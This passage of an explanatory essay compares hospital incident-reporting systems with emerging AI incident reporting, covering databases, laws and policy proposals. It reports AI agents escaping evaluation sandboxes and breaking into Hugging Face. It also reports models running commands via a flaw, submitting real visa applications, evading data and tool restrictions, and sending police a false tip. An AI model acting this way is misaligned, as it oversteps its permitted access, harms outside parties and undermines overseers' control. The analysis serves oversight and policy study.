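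American hospitals also acted on only some of the events they knew about. *Tracking Adverse Events* (Levy, 2012) reports that hospitals in the 2012 investigation had looked into 28 of 40 reported events and changed a policy after five. For the 2025 report, the inspectors had enough information on 48 captured events. Hospitals had investigated 17 of these and made improvements, such as extra training or closer monitoring, after 11.

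CIRS-AINS, the German anaesthetists' system, collects reports from many hospitals. Neuhaus, Holzschuh and colleagues (2020), in *Erkenntnisse aus 10 Jahren CIRS‑AINS*, analysed 6,013 reports from April 2010 to June 2019. About 58 per cent described incidents and 29 per cent near misses. The remaining 13 per cent were complaints, conflicts, warnings of overwork and other matters that did not belong in the system, and their share rose from 7 per cent in 2015 to 21 per cent. The system's experts analysed and commented on 36 per cent of all reports.

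The form includes a question about how often such an event happens in the reporter's department. In nearly a third of the reports the answer was at least once a month, and in 8 per cent it was almost daily. Staff clearly knew about these hazards already, and their hospitals had not removed them.

In the Austrian province of Styria, the public hospital company introduced a critical incident reporting system (CIRS) in all 23 of its hospitals. *Deployment of Critical Incident Reporting System (CIRS) in public Styrian hospitals* (Sendlhofer, Schweppe and colleagues, 2019) lists 295 reports in 2013 and 718 in 2017. The company's training and newsletters promoting the system probably explain much of the rise. In 2017 there was still only one report for every 25 health workers. The company asks staff to report falls, needle injuries and actual harm to patients through other channels, so the CIRS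 figures leave out many events that an English hospital would count.

The managers of CIRRNET, the Swiss network, evaluated it in *Nutzen und Nutzung von CIRRNET* (Paula and Kerker-Specker, 2022). About 18 per cent of Swiss hospitals belonged to the network, but they included many large ones and provided about a third of inpatient care. Nearly 3,000 people received its alerts, and most of the Swiss recipients whose employer was identifiable worked outside the member institutions. Experts in focus groups valued the alerts but said that hospitals often recognised a problem and lacked the means to deal with it. Downloads and expert opinions can show that people want the alerts, but not how many hospitals changed anything after receiving them.

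The network receives few reports, and the number varies. *CIRRNET-Aktivitätsbericht* (Paula and Kerker-Specker, 2024) records that members forwarded 432 reports in the year to October 2023 and 225 in the following year, when CIRRNET published two full alerts. In one of them, it warned staff not to trust automatically recorded vital signs too readily.

### Whether patients are safer

Thomas (2006) wrote in *Aviation Safety Methods* that no study clearly showed that reporting systems reduce errors or harm. Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey (2015) reviewed 43 studies in *How Effective Are Incident-Reporting Systems for Improving Patient Safety?* and found some evidence that hospitals had changed procedures or equipment in response to reports, but little evidence of better outcomes for patients. Paula and Kerker-Specker (2022) still found no proof of reduced harm in the literature. More recent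 work still focuses on process. For example, Louch, Macrae and colleagues (2025) reviewed 19 articles on how English health organisations investigated incidents and learned from them.

For *Errors in administration of parenteral drugs in intensive care units* (2009), Valentin and colleagues asked staff in 113 units across 27 countries to record every error with injected drugs over 24 hours. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of an error were about 30 per cent lower in units that had a critical incident reporting system. This is more striking because staff who are used to reporting would, if anything, be expected to record more errors. But units that set up a reporting system early may also have been better run in other ways, and a one-day survey cannot show whether the reporting system or the better management explains the difference.

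The Basel clinic for internal medicine introduced its CIRS in April 2007 and received 456 reports by October 2011. Scharein and Trendelenburg found that the clinic had less than half as many liability cases in 2007 to 2011 as in 2002 to 2006. They did not attribute the drop to the CIRS, because many other things influence liability cases and the clinic had no comparison group without the system. Patients may also sue years after their treatment, so some of the later cases could concern care from before 2007. The types and causes of reported incidents stayed much the same throughout.

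Howell and colleagues found a similar pattern across English hospitals, where those with more incident reports had fewer legal claims per bed. The Basel result therefore seems less likely to be a local coincidence, but the cause is still unclear. Hospitals whose staff report errors openly may also be better at explaining them to patients, who may then be less inclined to sue.

A proper test would introduce reporting on randomly chosen wards and have outside reviewers count harm on all wards. It may now be too late for this in many countries because hospitals already have reporting systems, as all 189 hospitals in the 2012 American investigation did.

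Direct observation can produce clearer results. The Bern researchers used their count of airway problems to identify the most frequent ones, and the department changed its practice to address them. Problems then fell from 15 to 11 per cent of procedures. That study had no control group either, but it measured the same thing before and after the change. The department's CIRS received only one report in the same period, so it could not have shown which problems were most frequent or that problems had declined.

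Paula and Kerker-Specker object that a lack of proof does not make reporting systems ineffective, and they point out that no hospital has been talking of abolishing its CIRS. They are right on the first point, but the second is weaker, because a hospital may keep a system simply because it costs little and regulators expect it. Individual cases provide better support. A reporting system that misses 99 incidents out of 100 can still reveal a hazard worth fixing. The single report in Bern led to a change in care, and earlier reports had led the department to revise its guidelines on giving insulin.

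### Why staff do not report

In the American studies, staff most often failed to report events because they did not think there was anything to report. In the 2025 study, they did not regard 46 per cent of the unreported events as harm, often because they saw them as known complications or side effects. They could not distinguish another 20 per cent from the patient's illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* (2025). Anonymity and legal protection address fear of punishment, which is the usual explanation for underreporting.

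Confusion about what to report also weakens compulsory reporting. Maxwell (2025), in *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 events they had captured, but they had reported five. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an infection did not meet the criteria, and others could not say whether they had reported it. Two of the unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

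Staff in Styria gave more everyday reasons for not reporting. They were busy and already had too much to document. When something nearly went wrong, they fixed it at once and did not think others could learn from it. Some also worried about reporting from a computer where they were logged in under their own name, although the hospital company guaranteed anonymity.

Pedersen and colleagues interviewed 21 anaesthesia staff in Bern, who mostly trusted the anonymity of their CIRS. Some, however, said that colleagues could always work out who had been involved, because people talk about a serious event to cope with it, and a later presentation of the case reminds them who was there. Several interviewees signed their reports because they wanted a personal reply. Most were unhappy with the feedback they got, because they wanted to hear what had changed rather than be advised to be more careful.

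Dekker and Laursen examined the role of fear more closely in *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007). They followed an unnamed organisation for two years. It had 1,400 employees, 400 of whom did safety-critical work. At first, employees had to report incidents to their line manager, who usually responded with a reminder or retraining. About six months into the study, the organisation let them report confidentially to a safety team of fellow operators.

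The number of reports rose, as expected if fear had held people back, but punishment had distorted reports more than it had prevented them. Employees had reported readily under the old system too. They quickly confessed to a simple error, the manager told them to watch out, and nobody asked further questions. One employee admitted, "I didn't tell the truth about what took place", and said the manager had encouraged this.

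In interviews after the change, employees said the main reason they reported more was that they could make a difference. They also valued talking to a colleague who understood the job. Dekker and Laursen worked closely with the new safety team, gave no figures for the rise and had no comparison group, so the study cannot establish how much each motive mattered. Still, the employees' answers fit the complaints from Bern. Staff who never hear of any improvement have little reason to spend time on a form, even when the penalty is removed.

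### Collecting less and investigating more

Carl Macrae, a British researcher who had studied how airlines deal with near misses, argued in *The problem with incident reporting* (2016) that hospitals had copied the wrong parts of aviation's model. In his view, they collected too many reports, did too little with them, and had come to treat them as statistics rather than as reasons to start an investigation.

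Neuhaus and colleagues contrast hospitals with other high-risk industries. Those industries ask for reports of events that reveal something serious, specific or surprising, and try to keep the number low enough to examine each one thoroughly. An independent group usually handles the reports. Hospitals tend to invite reports on anything relevant to safety, send them to managers and celebrate when the total goes up.

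Most reports to aviation's ASRS do not lead to an alert either, but ASRS has independent analysts who can question the reporter, which most hospitals lack.

Macrae's remedy of fewer and better reports also has a drawback. Nurses would have to decide which events are significant enough to report, and the American findings suggest that staff already dismiss many harmful events as normal. A hospital could avoid this by inviting reports on a broad range of events and choosing a few to investigate thoroughly. Many reports would still get no response, so the hospital would need to explain its choices to staff.

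Neuhaus and colleagues calculated that each hospital participating in the German system submitted only six or seven reports a year, which even a small team could handle. They were more concerned about the reports' content. In 38 per cent of reports the description had fewer than 100 words, and a growing number of reports described no incident at all. They suggest that staff may send complaints about understaffing to the CIRS because they have no better way to reach management. The reporter's own hospital could learn a good deal from such a complaint, though other hospitals would learn little.

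Even reports of serious incidents can contain too little information to analyse. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* found that vital information was missing from 31 of 81 reports that staff at Ninewells Hospital in Scotland had placed in the most serious category.

England's Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, published in 2022, ended the requirement to fully investigate every event above a set level of severity. Hospitals can now concentrate on the events from which they expect to learn most. This frees investigators' time, but it also makes it easier for a hospital to avoid investigating an embarrassing case.

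Automated text analysis could help with the reports that nobody has time to read. CIRRNET's management team, for example, amounted to one and a half full-time posts in 2022. Researchers at a technical university in Brandenburg used text analysis to compare CIRRNET's cases with those in local systems and to track new topics over the years. A group in Bern has analysed the mood expressed in the wording of reports, an approach that might one day give hospitals a quick indication of their safety culture. Software can find similar mix-ups among thousands of reports, but someone still has to visit the ward to learn details that the reporter left out.

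## Incident reporting for AI, 2020 to 2026

Hospitals borrowed aviation's confidential reporting, but the first large collection of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database, followed the NTSB's public database of aviation accidents and incidents. It also drew on a public list of numbered software security flaws. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) argued that companies kept repeating each other's mistakes with AI because they had no shared record of past failures, which the database was meant to provide.

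An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, under broader definitions, nearly did. The AI Incident Database started with more than 1,000 reports from the popular, trade and academic press, and it groups all reports on the same event under one number. Sean McGregor, its founder, gives the example of a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. Its risk officer could search the database and find an incident in which a user's "good morning" post was mistranslated as "attack them", leading to an arrest. The officer might then label translations as machine-generated.

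By September 2026 the AI Incident Database had reached incident number 1,697 and report number 7,977. ASRS usually receives more reports than that in a month. A pilot who writes to ASRS can explain why an instruction was misread, whereas most entries in the AI database come from journalists and other outsiders. In one entry from September 2026, a doctor's AI note-taking software added a false claim of illegal drug use to an Australian woman's medical record. Another concerns a Kansas police officer who used licence-plate readers to follow his estranged wife, a case that local television had covered almost four years earlier.

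The database accepts "near harm" events, but journalists seldom hear of an error that somebody caught in time. Two similar projects have the same weakness. The AIAAIC repository takes submissions from the public and includes events that could have caused harm, but only after they become public. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor searches reputable news media, and its definition of an incident requires actual harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

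AI incident databases are also short of money and staff. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes databases that depend on citizens' reports, volunteers and irregular donations. In December 2025 the Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed a national database where companies could report incidents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025).

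### What the law requires

Lawmakers in the EU, California and New York have made some reports compulsory. Sidhu and colleagues compare the definitions:

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models | Large developers of frontier models |
| What counts? | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Death or injury from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Same as California |
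| Deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, from January 2027 |
| Near misses? | No | Only under the deception clause | Only under the deception clause |

A separate EU rule requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

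The deception clause in California's law covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Apart from this clause, these laws cover harm that has already happened, whereas ASRS excludes accidents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

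In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Hugging Face said the intruder had reached a limited set of internal data and service credentials.

California officials said the event fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is unsurprising, because the law counts loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was reported hurt. The deception clause is the closest fit, but applying it would require finding that the agents had deceived OpenAI and that catastrophic risk had materially increased.

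OpenAI notified the EU authorities. But GovAI notes that EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The investigations that followed were voluntary and limited, and produced concrete lessons but left important questions open.

The public found out about the break-in anyway, but in this case a victim outside OpenAI had noticed the intrusion and could speak about it. If agents had broken only into OpenAI's own computers, the public would have depended on the company to disclose it.

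### Disclosures and demands in autumn 2026

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed in September that the federal government's new framework for overseeing the most powerful models had no process for companies to publicly report incidents caused by unreleased models.

On 9 October the AI developer Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a series of incidents involving its Claude models. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. The models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and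 September. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

Some of the names became public immediately. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, according to a State Department official, a model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them. Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form but found the real one when the copy failed to load.

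In July, another model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic noticed in late September. The police heard about it in early October and criticised the delay.

The White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded the same day by declaring that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and that this was "not optional". The statement named no penalty for companies that stayed silent. It also called Anthropic's incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government systems, a public rebuke to the company that had disclosed them. The government had good reason to insist that the people affected be told quickly, but other developers could also conclude that disclosure leads to trouble, while the penalty for silence is unknown.

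A week later, three federal agencies published more detailed advice: the US standards institute (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA). Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and thereby compromises the limits its operator had set. The definition excludes events in which a hacker tricked the agent into doing so.

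This definition doesn't require harm, and Hoefer considers the visa applications a good example of what it covers. A hospital would probably call them a near miss. The guidance has a separate category for a "control near-miss", an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If a filter had blocked the model before it reached the real visa form, that might have qualified. As written, the voluntary guidance covers far more than the laws do.

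At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' regulatory liability for the next 12 months, and possibly longer, because existing standards might discourage companies from sharing information. Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026) attributes this account to one administration official who asked not to be named. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026), which summarises Reuters, describes a discussion of possible approaches but no new legal protection.

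The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from liability when they share certain information about cyber threats, but it expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it. The act was written for attacks on computer systems, so even while it is in force, it may not cover incidents that involve no hacking, such as a model filling in the wrong form.

### GovAI's proposals

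GovAI published its brief in September, before most of these events. It recommends that lawmakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular AI agent;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
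6. try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and make sure the lessons reach the whole industry.

The second proposal would address the Hugging Face case most directly, since the agents were in an evaluation. The third resembles the NTSB's work more than ASRS's. The seventh goes further than ASRS, which cannot demand corrective action. It responds to a familiar problem in hospitals, where staff file reports and nothing changes.

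Compulsory near-miss reporting is harder to get right. Aviation's best-known near-miss system is voluntary. Companies would also need to know which near misses to report. A developer may run thousands of agents at once, and many will try something that a filter blocks. If developers must report every attempt, the authorities will receive more reports than anyone can read, as many hospitals did. If only "serious" near misses count, the developer decides which ones are serious. Sidhu and colleagues list a related unsolved problem, which is whether repeated failures, such as the 20 visa applications, count as one incident or many.

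The sixth proposal has a longer history. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argued that developers hold back information that could increase their legal exposure, and that regulators could overcome this by protecting them from liability that results from taking part in a reporting scheme. As Hoefer describes it, a candid report explains what failed, which safeguards fell short, and what the engineers knew at the time. Other developers need those details to avoid the same failure, but a plaintiff or prosecutor could use them to prove the company was negligent.

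### How well aviation's model fits

A pilot who reports to ASRS is usually describing his or her own mistake and wants to keep a licence. Under the new AI laws, the report comes from the company that built the model. The company worries about lawsuits, customers and investors, so a promise not to punish individuals does little to encourage it to report. Individuals' fears still matter inside the company, where an engineer who switched off a monitor or dismissed a strange log entry may be as reluctant to admit it as a nurse who picked up the wrong vial.

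A confidential channel for employees would be closer to the original model than a reporting duty on companies. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* describes a proposed US Department of Defense programme with a similar channel, through which staff and contractors could report AI systems that caused or could foreseeably cause unintended harm. California's law protects certain employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but whistleblowers mostly expose what their employer has done, and protecting them does not make it safer for people to admit their own errors.

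AI developers have better records than hospitals. If an anaesthetist forgets an incident, it may be lost, whereas an AI company can store every command an agent ran and reconstruct the event later. That removes some of the need for confessions, but it does not guarantee that anyone will look at the records. Anthropic took about two months to notice the false homicide tip, and the FAA had automated warnings about Reagan National long before the collision there. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 per cent of incidents. Logs also don't show why a team chose weak safeguards or ignored a warning, which is the sort of thing an ASRS analyst would ask about on the telephone. The company owns the logs, so outsiders see them only if it agrees or the law requires it.

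The choice of who collects the reports looks like the weakest part of the American arrangements. In 1975 the FAA found that pilots would not report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, so it had NASA collect the reports. In 2026 the chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, co-chaired the task force that demanded reports from AI companies. Days after leading AI companies signed a nonbinding safety agreement with President Trump, the FTC had raised the threat of legal action against AI companies over product safety, Eastland reported. The task force assigned Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, to design the reporting process.

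NIST's centre for advanced AI, which helped write the October guidance, is a more obvious counterpart to NASA because it is not a regulator. But PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised doubts about the centre's independence. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as one of the main design decisions.

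Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes a private insurer, owned by the AI companies, which would review incidents among peers. Each company would have money at stake in the others' safety, and so a reason to ask hard questions. They would also share an interest in keeping embarrassing findings private, so the insurer could supplement a public collector but would be a poor replacement for one.

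Even a trusted collector would struggle to keep the source of an AI incident report anonymous. Once ASRS removes a pilot's name, the report could have come from any of thousands of pilots. But only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model or the test could identify the developer, much as colleagues in a small hospital can guess who was involved. Competitors might use the information, and so might attackers if the flaw has not been fixed.

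Airlines also compete with one another, but they learned to share safety data. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are among the companies that have agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). It is unclear how much they use the agreement. Such a closed exchange could spread a warning quickly, but it would not inform the public.

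The most serious objection to safe harbours is that they could let companies escape responsibility. A pilot gains little from a risky descent and may die in it, but an AI company can profit from testing faster with weaker safeguards while strangers suffer part of the harm. The FAA's waiver is also a limited precedent because it excludes accidents and deliberate violations. Lawmakers who copied those limits would have to decide whether a break-in during a hacking test counts as an honest error or as the predictable result of poor precautions.

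The safe harbour in the federal proposal from November covers penalties from regulators. A decision by federal agencies not to impose penalties would not stop a state or an injured person from suing. A broader law could also block those lawsuits, which would give developers much more protection than pilots receive. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* also suggests an incentive that requires no immunity, in which developers would pay a deposit when they join a reporting scheme and get it back in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

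Lawmakers could also keep the report out of court and leave the underlying evidence available, as the American law on patient safety does with medical records. A company could then write frankly about its mistakes, and a victim could still use the logs to prove what happened. This works only if the logs exist, so GovAI's proposal on preserving data would need to take effect no later than the safe harbour. Otherwise a developer could report an incident under protection, routinely delete the logs, and leave the victim without evidence.
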